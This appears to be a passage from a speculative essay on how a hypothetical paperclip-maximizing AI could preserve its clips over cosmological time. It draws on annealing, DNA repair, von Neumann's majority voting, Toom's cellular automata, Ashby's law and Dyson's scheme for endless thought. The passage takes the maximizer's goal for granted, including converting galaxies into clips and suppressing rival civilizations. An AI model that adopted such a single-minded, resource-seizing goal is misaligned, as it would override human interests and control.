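Part of that gap exists because reliable memory needs more energy. *Refining Landauer's Stack* (2020) shows that for memories whose control signals look the same run forwards or backwards, the energy needed per bit rises without limit as errors become rarer. At the error rate of ordinary computer memory, about one failure in 10^22 writes, it is 66 kT per bit. At that rate, 73 bits at 2.7 K would take 1.1 eV, which is no longer negligible compared with the energy needed to move an atom.

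Sensing would probably take even more energy. To see a single atom with light, a machine would need a great many X-ray photons of about 5,000 eV each. A scanning needle uses less energy but reaches only the surface. Measuring electrical resistance, as Meigo and colleagues did to study radiation damage in copper, shows how much damage there is but not where.

For radiation damage, a maximizer could skip the search altogether. Heating a clip to about 600 K lets most displaced atoms find their own way back, and takes around 230 joules starting from deep cold, some of which the machine could reuse to warm the next clip. If one atom in a thousand is out of place, that works out at roughly 140 eV per defect. The machine never learns where any of the atoms were. Their stored energy leaves as heat and carries off far more entropy than the 73 bits require. Heating does nothing for a clip that has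 started to round off, except to speed up the rounding. (The heating figures are estimates from the textbook properties of iron.)

The extra energy needed to erase a bit in time τ is proportional to 1/τ, and drag on a slowly moving object behaves the same way, so a machine can make both small by working slowly. Bennett and colleagues draw this parallel: for a civilization that wants matter in particular arrangements, such as "galactic-scale art projects", leftover friction plays the role that computing errors play elsewhere. The coldest surroundings require extremely slow operation. Heat at temperature T cannot respond much faster than ħ/kT, which is about 100 billion years at the de Sitter temperature. A single erasure close to the bound would take longer than that, but if clips change only every 10^65 years, there is time for an enormous number of erasures between changes.

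Wear is harder to avoid, because repair machines consist of the same sort of matter as the clips. Suppose one kilogram of machinery can repair R kilograms of material, including other machines, in the time that material takes to wear out. Machines with a total mass m can then look after a stock of mass M only if

m/M ≥ 1/(R − 1)

If R is 1,000, machinery with a thousandth of the stock's mass is enough. As R falls towards 1, the machinery needed grows without limit, and below 1 the machines cannot keep up with their own decay. These results come from a simple balance, and nobody seems to have estimated R for such a machine. Moving parts can also weld together during long idle periods, just as touching clips can, so a machine that has been idle for a trillion years may have seized.

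## Whether repair requires thought or only automatic machinery

Some damage can be repaired without a plan or measurements. Annealing, for example, repairs radiation damage by heating a clip so that displaced atoms can move. An atom's neighbours determine where it belongs, so a displaced atom tends to drop into an empty site. Any empty site will do, because iron atoms are interchangeable.

Annealing can remove a paperclip's crystal defects, but it can't restore the clip's shape. Bent and straight wire are the same crystal, apart from some extra defects at the bends, so almost every atom has the same surroundings in both. If a collision flattens a clip, annealing leaves it flat, with very few crystal defects.

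Nickel-titanium wire, which opticians use in spectacle frames, is a partial exception. After mild bending it returns to a preset shape when warmed, because the bending only tilts the rows of atoms and each atom keeps its neighbours. This stops working once atoms have changed places, as they do when a clip slowly rounds off by tunnelling. To restore a lost shape, a machine needs a record of that shape from outside the damaged part. (This is standard metallurgy, applied to paperclips by inference.)

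### How cells repair DNA

Each of DNA's two strands determines the other, so a living cell can use one as a record for repairing the other. A hundred or more times a day in every human cell, water turns the DNA base cytosine into uracil, which doesn't belong in DNA. An enzyme that fits uracil cuts it out. Another enzyme opens the strand at the gap, a third inserts the base that pairs with the one opposite, and a fourth seals the join. The process requires chemical fuel, but no planning or learning from previous repairs.

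The procedure has blind spots. If damage strikes both strands at the same place, neither can serve as the template for the other. Some cytosines also carry a small chemical tag, and the same reaction turns these into thymine, a normal DNA base. The cell then has a mismatched pair in which both bases are legitimate, and it sometimes keeps the wrong one. Tagged sites mutate about ten times as often as ordinary ones. (These are textbook figures.)

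A paperclip has no second strand to serve as a template for repair, as DNA does, but all paperclips are alike, so one stored design can guide the repair of every clip. A machine could compare each clip with the design and bend it back into shape, or melt it and remake it. This repair is automatic, but it can continue only while both the design and the machine remain intact.

### Redundancy and the majority vote

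John von Neumann (1952) shows in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* that in each cycle, a simple memory that flips by mistake with probability ε loses a fraction 2ε of its remaining advantage over guessing. If ε is 0.001, the memory is right only 57% of the time after a thousand cycles.

His remedy is to keep three copies and take a majority vote. If each copy fails independently with probability p per cycle, the vote goes wrong only when at least two copies fail together:

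P = 3p² − 2p³ ≈ 3p²

After each vote, the machine resets any copy that disagreed. Three such groups can then vote among themselves, and so on. The table starts from p = 0.001 and assumes that the voters never fail.

| Levels of voting | Copies | Chance of failure per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10^-3 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 × 10^-6 |
| 2 | 9 | 2.7 × 10^-11 |
| 3 | 27 | 2.2 × 10^-21 |
| 6 | 729 | About 10^-162 |

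A machine that voted once a second until the largest black holes had gone, in 10^100 years, would go through about 3 × 10^107 cycles. With 729 copies, its chance of ever losing the design would be about 10^-54. (A single vote among 27 copies would be more reliable than three nested levels, since 14 copies would have to fail instead of as few as 8, but it needs a more complicated voter.)

Perfect voters don't exist, and the result depends heavily on them. If a voter also fails with probability ε, the error rate after each vote is

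η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

where η is the error rate before it. Repeated voting then settles at about ε + 3ε². With ε at 0.001 that is 0.001003, slightly worse than having one copy and no voter for a single cycle, although the error no longer builds up. If ε is 1/6 or more, voting cannot preserve anything. A fully rigorous version of the method for arbitrary circuits requires ε below 0.73% and roughly triples the number of parts for each step of the calculation. A calculation 160 steps deep would take about 2 × 10^76 parts.

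Von Neumann avoids this by having no final voter. Each signal travels along a bundle of N wires and counts as "yes" if at least 93% of them are on, and "no" if at most 7% are. After each operation, a restoring stage shuffles the wires, groups them in threes and sets each wire to the majority value of its group. If 10% of the wires are wrong, one restoring stage with perfect parts reduces that to 2.8%, and a second to 0.2%. The shuffling is essential because without it the same wires keep being grouped together and a mistake can perpetuate itself.

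With parts that fail once in 200 operations, von Neumann calculates that a bundle of 10,000 wires malfunctions about once in 6 billion operations. With 20,000 wires the chance falls to 2.8 × 10^-19. (A later editor's recalculation gives chances two to three times as high.) A computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of 14,000 to run for eight hours between errors. A nervous system with 10^13 parts would need about 28,000 to run for 10,000 years. Reliability therefore costs a great deal at the start and very little afterwards. For a machine that bends clips, the equivalent of a bundle would be many small tools that each do part of the work, so that no single tool could ruin a clip. (That extension is an inference.)

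Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, reach a similar conclusion about anything that can restore itself from a backup. If each copy has a chance µ of destruction in each period, the chance of surviving for ever is

P = ∏ (1 − µ^N(t))

where N(t) is the number of copies in period t. A fixed number of copies gives a P of zero, but P is above zero if the number grows as the logarithm of time. With µ at 0.001, that means slightly more than one extra copy for every thousandfold increase in elapsed time, or about 36 copies by cycle 10^107. This is far fewer than 729, because they assume that a destroyed copy is obviously destroyed, and a single survivor can then replace all the others. Majority voting also covers copies that have gone wrong without any outward sign.

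### Memory made of simple cells

Shuffling 20,000 wires takes a lot of wiring, which a *cellular automaton* avoids. It is a grid of identical cells, each of which repeatedly updates its state based only on nearby cells. Suppose the cells in a flat grid all start at 0 or all start at 1, so that the grid stores one bit. Random noise keeps flipping individual cells, and the problem is to find a local rule that preserves the original majority.

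Andrei Toom found a rule in which each cell takes the majority value among itself, its northern neighbour and its eastern neighbour. Consider a square island of 1s in a grid of 0s. The cell at the island's north-eastern corner has a 0 to its north and a 0 to its east, so it changes to 0. The cells to its west and south then change for the same reason, and the island shrinks diagonally from that corner. A square 100 cells wide is gone after 199 steps if no new errors arrive.

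Toom's rule works because its choice of neighbours is lopsided. If each cell voted with all four of its neighbours instead, a cell on the straight edge of an island of 1s would have four 1s among the five votes and stay at 1. Large islands would therefore survive, and noise that produces 1s more often than 0s could enlarge them. *Noise-resilient sequential circuits for generating quantum order* (2026) explains that Toom's rule still has two steady states under such biased noise, provided that both error rates are low enough. *Phase transitions in probabilistic cellular automata* (2013) states that this holds for any degree of bias.

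Toom's rule fits in a table of eight lines, one for each combination of three bits. A grid of a million cells has 2^1,000,000 possible states, but the same eight lines are enough to repair any damage such a memory can survive.

The rule can also protect a calculation. In a three-dimensional design that the computer scientist Péter Gács described in *A new version of Toom's proof* (2021), many copies of a program run side by side. Each cell first takes Toom's majority vote within a plane of corresponding cells, then carries out the next step of the program along its own line. Gács also found a way to preserve a bit in a single row of cells, which is much harder because a cell at the edge of an island can't determine which side is wrong. Blocks of cells simulate a more reliable automaton, blocks of those simulate a still more reliable one, and so on. *Squeezing codes* (2025) calls this one-dimensional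 construction "extremely complicated", but although the design is complicated, the finished cells still follow one fixed rule.

These results come with conditions:

- The error rate must be below a critical value, which depends on the rule.
- Faults must be temporary. According to Gács, in *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization*, they may change a cell's state but not the rule it follows.
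- Toom's theorem assumes that all cells update at the same moment. *Exploring the Landscape of Non-Equilibrium Memories with Neural Cellular Automata* (2025) notes that the theorem covers no other case, although Gács has built an automaton whose cells update at irregular times.
- The grid must be large. Any finite noisy grid eventually forgets, but in the known examples that work, the time this takes seems to grow exponentially with size.

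Automatic repair rules such as Toom's rule also need a steady supply of energy. A magnet holds its direction because reversing it would take energy, but Toom's rule does not lower any energy, according to *Colloquium* (2023). Nor could it run in a system at equilibrium, where every change happens as often as its reverse. Reversible rules don't solve the problem, because they only spread the noise around. According to *Reversible cellular automata in presence of noise rapidly forget everything*, a region n cells across becomes indistinguishable from random noise after a number of steps proportional to log n, so making it a thousand times wider barely delays this.

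At an error rate of 0.001, noise adds about 0.011 bits of entropy per cell per cycle. Landauer's bound implies that removing it at 2.7 K takes at least 3 × 10^-25 joules. Gács remarks that nobody could build his three-dimensional computer to arbitrary size, because every cell steadily produces heat and would need its own path for that heat to escape. A flat memory avoids this problem because it can radiate heat from both faces.

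When the fuel runs out, noise erases such a memory within a few thousand cycles. A maximizer should therefore store the design in something heavy and cold that rarely changes, and correct it only occasionally. Sandberg and colleagues expect that a far-future civilization could do this, though it would always need to make some corrections at a very low rate.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The case for continued thought can draw on British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's 1956 law that "only variety can destroy variety". Suppose a system faces D kinds of disturbance and its regulator has R possible responses. If no two disturbances lead to the same outcome under the same response, there must be at least D/R outcomes. With twelve kinds of fault and four tools, for instance, there must be at least three outcomes, and only one of them can be an intact clip.

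One argument for using a thinking machine is that if the universe can damage clips in endlessly many ways, a fixed machine will eventually encounter damage it has no response to, while a thinking machine could invent a new response.

The law sets a minimum number of responses but not how the regulator produces them, so a stored table with enough lines satisfies it as well as a mind does. A stronger version of the argument is that the table would be too large to store. If 300 separate things can each be right or wrong, the table needs a line for each of about 2 × 10^90 combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Perhaps the machine must therefore work out its responses as it goes.

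DNA repair and Toom's rule show how a small table can cover many possible faults. The uracil enzyme works at any of billions of positions in the genome because it moves along the strand and does the same thing everywhere. Local rules also handle most combinations of faults by repairing each fault separately. They fail when faults interact, for example if heating one clip warms and softens the clip beside it. Discovering such interactions takes intelligence, but the maximizer could look for them by experiment before conversion ended, while it still had plenty of energy.

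It also helps to list responses by the damage and not by its cause. A machine that compares a clip with the stored design and corrects the difference doesn't need to know whether dust, radiation or an unknown process bent the wire. The causes may be endless, but a clip can only lose material, gain material, change composition, change shape, move or break. (No source seems to apply Ashby's law to this case, and this list is an inference.)

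### The good regulator theorem

Roger Conant and Ashby went further in a 1970 paper whose title claimed that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Modelling sounds much closer to thought than having a long list of responses.

They proved something narrower. In the version of the theorem given in *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026), the simplest of the best regulators must be a homomorphic image of the system, roughly a simplified copy that changes in step with it. The theorem assumes perfect knowledge of the system's state. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) describes the theorem's premises as highly unlikely to hold in real settings.

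Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that the original proof doesn't establish the claim in its title, because a good regulator may be needlessly complicated and not match the system at all. They prove instead that an outside observer can consistently describe any good regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them in response to what it senses. They treat the agent and its surroundings as two machines that affect each other, and pick out a set of good states, such as those in which a room is between 19 and 25 °C. The agent is a good regulator if the combined system, once inside some collection of these good states, never leaves it.

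This applies to a much wider range of agents, but the beliefs belong to the observer's description, and the model may be trivial. A device that never does anything would count as a good regulator of a paperclip that stays intact by itself. An observer could describe the device as always believing that the clip is safe. (This extreme case follows from Virgo and colleagues' definition, though paperclips are not their subject.)

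*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) argues that the theorem gives no support to machine consciousness, and observes that a thermostat also has a model in the relevant sense. For upkeep, the difference between having a model and revising it matters more. A repair machine must in some sense contain a model of paperclips and of how they fail, but if paperclips and the laws of physics stay the same, the model its designer built in never needs to change.

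### When every copy fails together

The numbers in the voting table hold only if copies fail independently. Suppose one failure in a thousand has a cause that strikes all the copies at once, such as a flaw in a shared design. These shared failures would happen with a chance of 10^-6 per cycle, so twenty-seven copies with perfect voters would fail with that chance instead of 2 × 10^-21, and adding more copies would not help. Von Neumann called it unrealistic to assume that every part has the same constant chance of failure, whatever its history or surroundings.

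Sandberg and Armstrong show that partial overlap is much less serious. If half the copies always survive or fail together and the others are independent, roughly twice as many copies give the same protection. But they expect risks that affect every copy to dominate in practice, and call the instability of matter the ultimate example.

An open-ended thinker could help with a shared fault, but only if the fault leaves the thinker working. Proton decay would not spare it, since the thinker would lose protons at the same rate as everything else. To guard against a design flaw, the maximizer could build ten kinds of repair machine from different materials and have each check the others' work, which takes a lot of ingenuity, but only in advance.

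Repair machines also break down, but they can repair one another in a loop, so the chain of repair does not necessarily have to end with something intelligent. In cells, the enzymes that repair DNA also repair the genes that encode them. Sandberg and Armstrong similarly treat the systems that manage copies as further copies, with a higher level that replaces faulty managers. The number of managers, like the number of copies, then needs to grow only with the logarithm of time.

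Broken hardware violates the condition that faults be temporary, because a broken part keeps following the wrong rule. Cells handle this by constantly discarding enzymes and building new ones from the genes, so a defective enzyme does harm only until it is replaced. Repair machines could do the same on a schedule. They would still have to repair material faster than they wore out, and planning would not remove that limit.

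### What could still be a surprise

Responding to an unpredictable event does not always require thought. Nobody can calculate the exact paths of drifting piles of clips far in advance, because small errors in their positions grow. But a device that measures the distance to the next pile and pushes away when that distance gets too small needs no long-range forecast.

The table sorts the possible threats by whether thinking after the conversion could improve on a response prepared before it. (It is an inference from the physics of decay.)

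| Threat | Response prepared in advance | Could later thought help? |
|---|---|---|
| Displaced atoms | Heat the clip | No |
| Bending or rounding | Restore the stored design | No |
| Piles drifting together | Push one aside | No |
| Proton decay | Recast worn clips into fewer good ones | Only by finding a better recovery process |
| Change in dark energy | Follow a different schedule if the sky cools or warms unexpectedly | Little |
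| Flaw shared by all repair machines | Switch to another design | Yes, if the thinker still works |
| Intelligent rival | Fixed defences | Yes |
| Slow process unknown at the time of design | Restore the stored design | Yes, if there is some warning |

Defence against an intelligent rival is the clearest case for thought, because a rival can study a fixed defence until it finds a weakness. Sandberg and colleagues propose that a civilization which sleeps through the present era would leave autonomous systems on guard. These systems would have to stop younger civilizations from launching self-copying probes, and might meet an equally advanced neighbour at the border. Those tasks seem to require thought, though Sandberg and colleagues don't specify how intelligent the systems would be.

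If dark energy is constant, the danger ends once expansion has isolated the home cluster, and Sandberg and colleagues note that physical isolation could then protect its borders. To be safe, a maximizer might need guards that can think for a trillion years, which is one part in 10^88 of the time until the largest black holes disappear. If dark energy fades, the cluster may never become isolated, and the guards would have to stay.

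Slow processes are a harder problem, because no experiment can run for 10^65 years. The maximizer could measure tunnelling in lighter atoms, which tunnel sooner, or heat iron to speed up ordinary diffusion, but it would have to extrapolate far beyond its results. Physicists still disagree about whether gravity makes matter evaporate and whether protons decay. The maximizer, a far more capable investigator, would settle much of this before it finished the conversion, but it could not rule out a process so slow that the first sign appeared after 10^40 years.

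Even then, thought would help only against an unexpected process that damages clips slowly, that the standard repair procedure doesn't fix or makes worse, and that some new procedure could stop. Nothing in known physics requires such a process to exist. If a process only bends or wears the clips, the standard procedure already deals with it. Nothing helps against a process that destroys all matter equally, or against vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at almost the speed of light and arrive without warning.

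### Thinking before the conversion and after it

*Exploring the Landscape of Non-Equilibrium Memories with Neural Cellular Automata* recently used machine learning to find new rules that protect a bit from noise, including some that Toom's theorem doesn't cover. Once found, each rule is a fixed table that a cell can follow forever without further learning.

Most of the thinking behind a repair system can be done once. A maximizer can choose the alloy, test the tools, look for shared flaws and list responses while stars still provide energy. Self-repair needs only automatic machinery, and vigilance mostly needs sensors, although *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* counts both as thinking that never stops.

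What remains is the occasional review of something new. Slow processes become visible on timescales that differ by factors of ten, so it would be reasonable to review the clips each time the age of the universe has grown tenfold. There would be about 90 reviews between now and the year 10^100. If each took a thousand years, the thinking would add up to 90,000 years. In between, the thinker could be switched off, with sensors to wake it early if a clip changed in a way that the table did not cover. (The schedule is only an illustration. Krauss and Starkman argue that any alarm clock must eventually fail, which would be a problem for this arrangement too.)

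The thinker would also take up very little matter. Iron from a galaxy of 100 billion suns would make about 3 × 10^25 piles of clips, each 10 kilometres in radius. Suppose the maximizer gives up one of those piles and uses the mass for a dormant computer and its fuel. For an agent that counts clip-seconds, this pays off if the computer has a chance greater than about 3 × 10^-26 of saving all the others from early destruction. Nobody could confidently put the chance of a manageable surprise below that. So physics gives no specific reason to keep thinking, but a maximizer that weighed such tiny probabilities might keep a sleeping mind anyway. (Keeping up research in the hope of new physics that would allow more clips is a separate motive.)

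The same arithmetic also counts against keeping a dormant computer. A computer that can change the repair procedure can also make it worse, through a fault, a mistaken theory or a corrupted goal. If it is more likely to ruin the clips than to save them, the maximizer should leave it out, and no one knows how to estimate either probability to one part in 10^25. Several computers of different designs could vote on a new plan before any machine acted on it, but this helps only to the extent that their mistakes are independent.

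## Dyson's scheme for endless thought on finite energy

If a maximizer keeps a thinking caretaker to handle surprises that automatic machinery can't, the caretaker has to run on fuel the maximizer set aside. A mind that uses power at a steady rate will eventually empty any finite store of energy. In *Time Without End*, Dyson argued that a mind could think forever on a finite store if it cooled and slowed down in the right way. He was writing about humanity's descendants, but the argument applies to anything that processes information. In the abstract of a later talk, NASA's *Life in the Universe*, he said the paper contained "a lot of unbridled speculation".

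### What Dyson assumed

Dyson assumed a universe that expands for ever at a slowing rate, because in 1979 nobody had evidence of dark energy. The background radiation in such a universe gets ever closer to absolute zero. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) cites a later text by Dyson to support the claim that the scheme fails if the expansion keeps accelerating.

Dyson also assumed that protons never decay, although in a note added before publication he mentioned "a spate of papers" on unified theories in which they do.

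A third assumption is that the laws of physics stay the same. Dyson's best evidence came from a natural nuclear reactor that ran in Gabon about two billion years ago. How strongly the isotope samarium-149 absorbs neutrons depends on a delicate balance between nuclear energies, and the samarium left in the ore shows that this balance has hardly changed since. He concluded that the nuclear and electrical forces cannot have changed by more than a few parts in 10^18 per year. Even a limit this tight allows large changes over the times his scheme covers.

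The last assumption is philosophical. Dyson asked whether a copy of his brain in different materials would think it was him. If consciousness needs a particular substance, life needs liquid water and constant warmth, and a finite supply of fuel can support it only for a finite time. He called himself a philosophical optimist and assumed that consciousness depends only on structure. A maximizer could ignore the question, since its caretaker has to plan well but doesn't have to be conscious.

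Dyson's example of a body for such a mind is a cloud of charged dust grains that organizes itself by electromagnetic forces, an idea from Fred Hoyle's novel *The Black Cloud*. Dyson admitted that he did not know what would serve as muscle, nerve or eye at very low temperatures.

### How temperature sets the speed of thought

The *biological scaling hypothesis* is about copying a living creature so that every energy in the copy is λ times the original:

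H_c = λUHU⁻¹

H is the creature's Hamiltonian, which in quantum mechanics gives a system's possible energies and determines how the system changes over time. U matches each state of the original to a state of the copy. Under the hypothesis, if the original lives at temperature T and the copy at λT, in surroundings scaled the same way, the copy is alive and has the same experiences at λ times the speed.

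Dyson's hypothesis is plausible because energy sets the pace of change in quantum mechanics. If every energy is halved, the same sequence of states takes twice as long. Heat also disturbs the copy no more than the original, because the odds of a disturbance depend on the ratio of energy to temperature, which is the same in both. But Dyson says no experiment can test the hypothesis at present. It also doesn't describe what happens when an existing animal, such as a lizard, gets colder, because the animal's metabolism slows exponentially. Each copy has to be built for its own temperature.

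If the speed of thought is proportional to temperature, the total amount of thought up to time t is

u(t) = f ∫ T(t′) dt′

Dyson calls u *subjective time* and sets f at 1/300 per kelvin per second, so a mind at 300 K has one "moment of consciousness" each second. Freese and Kinney, in *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe*, find the same dependence on temperature by counting computations. By the uncertainty principle, a system with energy of about kT needs a time of at least ħ/kT to change its state, so a colder computer can take fewer steps per second.

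Dyson then measures a mind's *complexity*, Q, by the entropy it produces in each moment. A person gives off about 200 watts of heat at 300 K. In one second this produces 0.67 joules per kelvin of entropy, or 7 × 10^22 bits, which he rounds to 10^23. For the whole human species he uses 10^33. Krauss and Starkman point out that much of a body's heat has nothing to do with thinking, and suggest that a conscious civilization needs a Q of at least 2^50 to 2^100, or roughly 10^15 to 10^30 bits.

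Each moment produces heat kQT, and moments arrive at a rate fT. The power is therefore

P = kfQT²

A mind at half the temperature thinks half as fast on a quarter of the power, so each thought takes half the energy. If the temperature falls quickly enough, but not too quickly, the total energy stays finite while the number of thoughts grows without limit. Freese and Kinney show that this would work if the temperature T fell with time t as t^-α, with α above 1/2 and no greater than 1.

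### Why slowing down is not enough

The mind also has to get rid of its heat, and in empty space it can only radiate it. A solid radiator does better if it is spread out to expose more surface. But once it is so thin that radiation from every part escapes freely, spreading it further gains nothing. Dyson proved that N electrons can never radiate more than

P_max = 2.84 Ne²(kT)³/(mħ²c³)

where e and m are the electron's charge and mass, and c is the speed of light. His proof covers electromagnetic radiation from electrons, by far the most important kind here. Krauss and Starkman add that neutrinos and gravitational waves carry away even less heat at low temperatures, because their output falls off faster.

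As the mind's temperature T drops, the heat it produces falls as T², but the heat it can radiate falls as T³. Below some temperature, the mind produces heat faster than it can radiate it away. This minimum temperature is proportional to Q/N, where Q is the mind's complexity and N is the number of electrons it has.

Dyson's formula gives a minimum temperature of about (Q/N) × 0.007 K, but he states it as (Q/N) × 10^-12 K, and both later papers repeat the latter figure. For a society as complex as humanity with the 10^42 electrons of the Earth's biosphere, the minimum is therefore 7 × 10^-12 K, about seven billion times his value.

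The error doesn't affect his argument, because any fixed minimum temperature means a minimum power. At 7 × 10^-12 K, humanity's thinking would take about 2 × 10^-15 watts. All the energy the Sun radiates in its lifetime would last some 10^51 years at that rate, and then the thinking would stop. (The corrected minimum and this example are arithmetic from Dyson's formulas.)

### Hibernation

Dyson's solution is for the mind to think in bursts and let its radiator go on shedding heat while it sleeps. The sleeping mind is much colder than the radiator and produces almost no heat. If it is awake for a fraction g of the time, its subjective time and average power become

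u = f ∫ gT dt′ and P = kfQgT²

The radiator only has to emit the average power, so the minimum temperature is also multiplied by g. If g falls in proportion to T, the minimum falls as fast as the mind cools, so the mind never reaches it.

Suppose that both fall as a power of time, with T = T₀(t/t₀)^-α and g = (t/t₀)^-α, where T₀ is 300 K and t₀ is the present age of the universe. The integral of t^-p from now to infinity is finite only if p is greater than 1. That gives two conditions:

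- The rate of thought, gT, falls as t^-2α. Total thought is infinite if 2α is at most 1, so α can be no more than 1/2.
- The power, gT², falls as t^-3α. Total energy is finite if 3α is more than 1, so α must be greater than 1/3.

Any α between 1/3 and 1/2 meets both conditions. The mind must also stay warmer than the background radiation, or it cannot lose heat. In Dyson's open universe the background temperature eventually falls as 1/t, faster than the mind cools, so this condition holds too.

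Dyson picks α = 3/8 as an example, which gives

u = 4fT₀t₀(t/t₀)^(1/4) and P = kfQT₀²(t/t₀)^(-9/8)

Total thought grows as the fourth root of time, so it doubles each time the universe becomes 16 times older. The energy needed for all future time is 8kfQT₀²t₀. For a society as complex as humanity, Dyson estimates this at 6 × 10^37 erg (6 × 10^30 joules), "about as much energy as the sun radiates in eight hours".

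The Sun radiates 3.8 × 10^26 watts, so it would produce Dyson's printed total in 4.4 hours. For a universe 10 billion years old, his formula gives 1.0 × 10^38 erg, or 7.6 hours of sunlight, so his figure of eight hours fits the formula better than the printed total does. With the modern age of 13.8 billion years, the formula gives about 10 hours. On any of these figures, one star could supply the society many times over, and Dyson estimates that a galaxy could support a society 10^24 times as complex.

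Dyson's scheme has no equivalent in a universe that collapses. The background radiation heats up as the end approaches, and a mind whose temperature rises with it needs infinite energy for a finite amount of thought. Dyson found that heating up faster or slower than the background does not help.

### A memory that keeps growing

A mind that thinks forever with a fixed memory eventually has to erase old memories to make room for new ones. Dyson thought immortality hardly worthwhile if it meant forgetting the past. Digital memory can't grow forever, because a society with a finite number of atoms can build only a finite number of bits.

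Dyson proposed *analog memory*, which stores information in a quantity that can vary continuously, such as the angle between two stars. Its capacity is the number of digits to which someone can measure the angle. As the universe expands and the stars move apart, that number grows as the logarithm of time. If the precision improves in proportion to the age of the universe, each doubling of the age adds one bit, which works out to about 300 bits between the years 10^10 and 10^100. He says measurements of atomic frequencies could work the same way.

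The memory grows extremely slowly, even for a mind that is slowing down. On Dyson's schedule, each doubling of total thought adds only four bits per angle, so the mind has to forget nearly everything it thinks. Noyes and Lindesay note in *Scientific Eschatology* that the method requires entropy with no upper limit, which Dyson's universe allows but a universe with a cosmic horizon does not.

### A caretaker on Dyson's schedule

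The table applies Dyson's example to a caretaker that starts now at 300 K. A moment is the thinking a mind at 300 K does in one second. The wait is an average that includes sleep.

| Age of the universe (years) | Temperature when awake (K) | Wait per moment of thought | Moments so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 0.05 | 1 year | 4 × 10^20 |
| 10^40 | 2 × 10^-9 | 10^15 years | 4 × 10^25 |
| 10^65 | 7 × 10^-19 | 6 × 10^33 years | 7 × 10^31 |
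| 10^100 | 5 × 10^-32 | 10^60 years | 4 × 10^40 |

(These figures, and the rest of this discussion of caretakers, are arithmetic and inference from Dyson's formulas. Constant dark energy would stop the schedule at about 5 × 10^95 years, when the caretaker reached the de Sitter temperature.)

If damage occurs at a constant rate, the amount that builds up between one moment of thought and the next grows as t^(3/4). This can be acceptable if the damage is slow. At 10^65 years, an inspection that takes a million moments lasts 6 × 10^39 years, far less than the 10^65 years Dyson estimates an iron atom takes to tunnel out of place.

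A collision is over in an instant, however cold the caretaker is, so automatic machinery has to handle fast damage. *Slysh haloes* (2026) similarly points out that civilizations that sleep through the present era would still need infrastructure to monitor and maintain things in the meantime.

The caretaker's own atoms also tunnel, and cooling does not slow the tunneling. By about 10^107 years, a single moment of thought would take longer than 10^65 years, so the caretaker's structure would change before it could finish a thought. Something faster would have to repair it. The scaling hypothesis avoids this problem by assuming that a suitable copy exists at every temperature, but no one has shown how to build one from ordinary atoms.

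In his last lecture, Dyson calculates that caretakers in different galaxies could exchange an unlimited amount of information over all future time using two stations, each with a kilogram of electrons (the amount in about four tonnes of iron). For moderately distant galaxies, the transmitter would need about 10^16 joules in total, roughly what a large power station produces in a year. As the stations move apart, they use lower frequencies, which take less energy per photon and are easier to receive.

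A maximizer may not need endless thought, though. A 200-watt mind at room temperature would use about 6 × 10^14 joules for ninety reviews of a thousand years each, spread out up to the year 10^100. Fusing one kilogram of hydrogen into iron releases more than that. A society as complex as humanity could do the same reviews on about 7 million tonnes of hydrogen, less than the mass of a small asteroid. These totals leave out the energy needed to store the fuel, keep the sensors running and wake the caretaker.

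Unlike the energy needed for thought, the energy needed to reshape a clip doesn't fall with the temperature. If clips keep losing their shape at a constant rate, the total energy needed to restore them grows in proportion to time and eventually exceeds any finite store. The caretaker would then have to stop repairing its clips, though it could go on thinking about them for ever.

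## Krauss and Starkman's objections and the replies

Dyson's scheme lets a mind think forever on finite fuel by cooling, slowing down and sleeping for longer and longer. In 1999 the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman sent Dyson a paper, published in 2000, arguing that no mind could do this in any universe that expands forever. The three argued by email for at least two years. In *Is Life Analog or Digital?* (2001), Dyson concluded that both sides might be right, because they made different assumptions about the nature of life. Some of Krauss and Starkman's objections are much stronger than others.

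### Fuel that nobody can collect

Dyson's scheme already assumed a finite store of energy, so a proof that the store must be finite does not undermine it. The proof only rules out the easier case, in which a civilization keeps finding more fuel and never has to conserve it.

If the universe's expansion is not accelerating, an unlimited amount of matter may eventually come within range, but Krauss and Starkman argue that it thins out too fast for anyone to gather an unlimited amount. In a flat universe that contains only matter, the density falls as 1/t², where t is the age of the universe. If each kilogram of machinery sweeps the same volume every year, the mass it collects per year also falls as 1/t², so the total it ever collects is finite. The total remains finite even if the machines turn everything they collect into more machines. To collect an unlimited amount, each kilogram would have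 to sweep a yearly volume that grows at least in proportion to t.

Only a long-range force could reach that far. Electric forces cancel over large distances because matter contains equal amounts of positive and negative charge, so only gravity is left. But in almost every expanding universe, an object can pull in only a finite amount of matter before expansion carries the rest away. The exception is a flat universe containing only matter, where clumps may keep merging. In a later article for *Scientific American*, Krauss and Starkman estimate that most of the accessible matter in such a universe, and anyone living on it, would collapse into black holes after about 10^33 years.

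Radiation is even harder to collect, because expansion stretches photons as well as spreading them out. When distances double, the density of matter falls eightfold and that of radiation sixteenfold. The best collector Krauss and Starkman found is a black hole, whose capture area grows as the square of its mass. Since capturing radiation enlarges the hole and lets it capture more, its growth could in principle run away. They calculate that this happens only if the hole starts with about 10,000 times the mass of the visible universe.

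Going out to collect the energy doesn't help either, because a moving collector slows down as it sweeps things up. *Universal Limits on Computation* adds that energy beamed home becomes less useful on the way because expansion stretches the beam. Krauss and Starkman also considered cosmic strings, hypothetical threads of concentrated energy left over from the early universe, which a civilization could cut and use up from the loose end. But any process that lets a civilization cut a string also happens naturally, and pairs of black holes would eventually form along the strings and consume them.

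In *Indefinite Information Processing in Ever-expanding Universes*, Barrow and Hervik describe a source of energy that this survey leaves out. If space expands slightly faster in one direction than in another, radiation that starts at a uniform temperature stretches and cools more in the faster direction, and an engine can run on the temperature difference. Gravitational waves sustain the uneven expansion. They find that the total information processed can grow without limit, though perhaps only as the logarithm of time. This is possible even if the engine's efficiency falls towards zero, provided it falls slowly enough.

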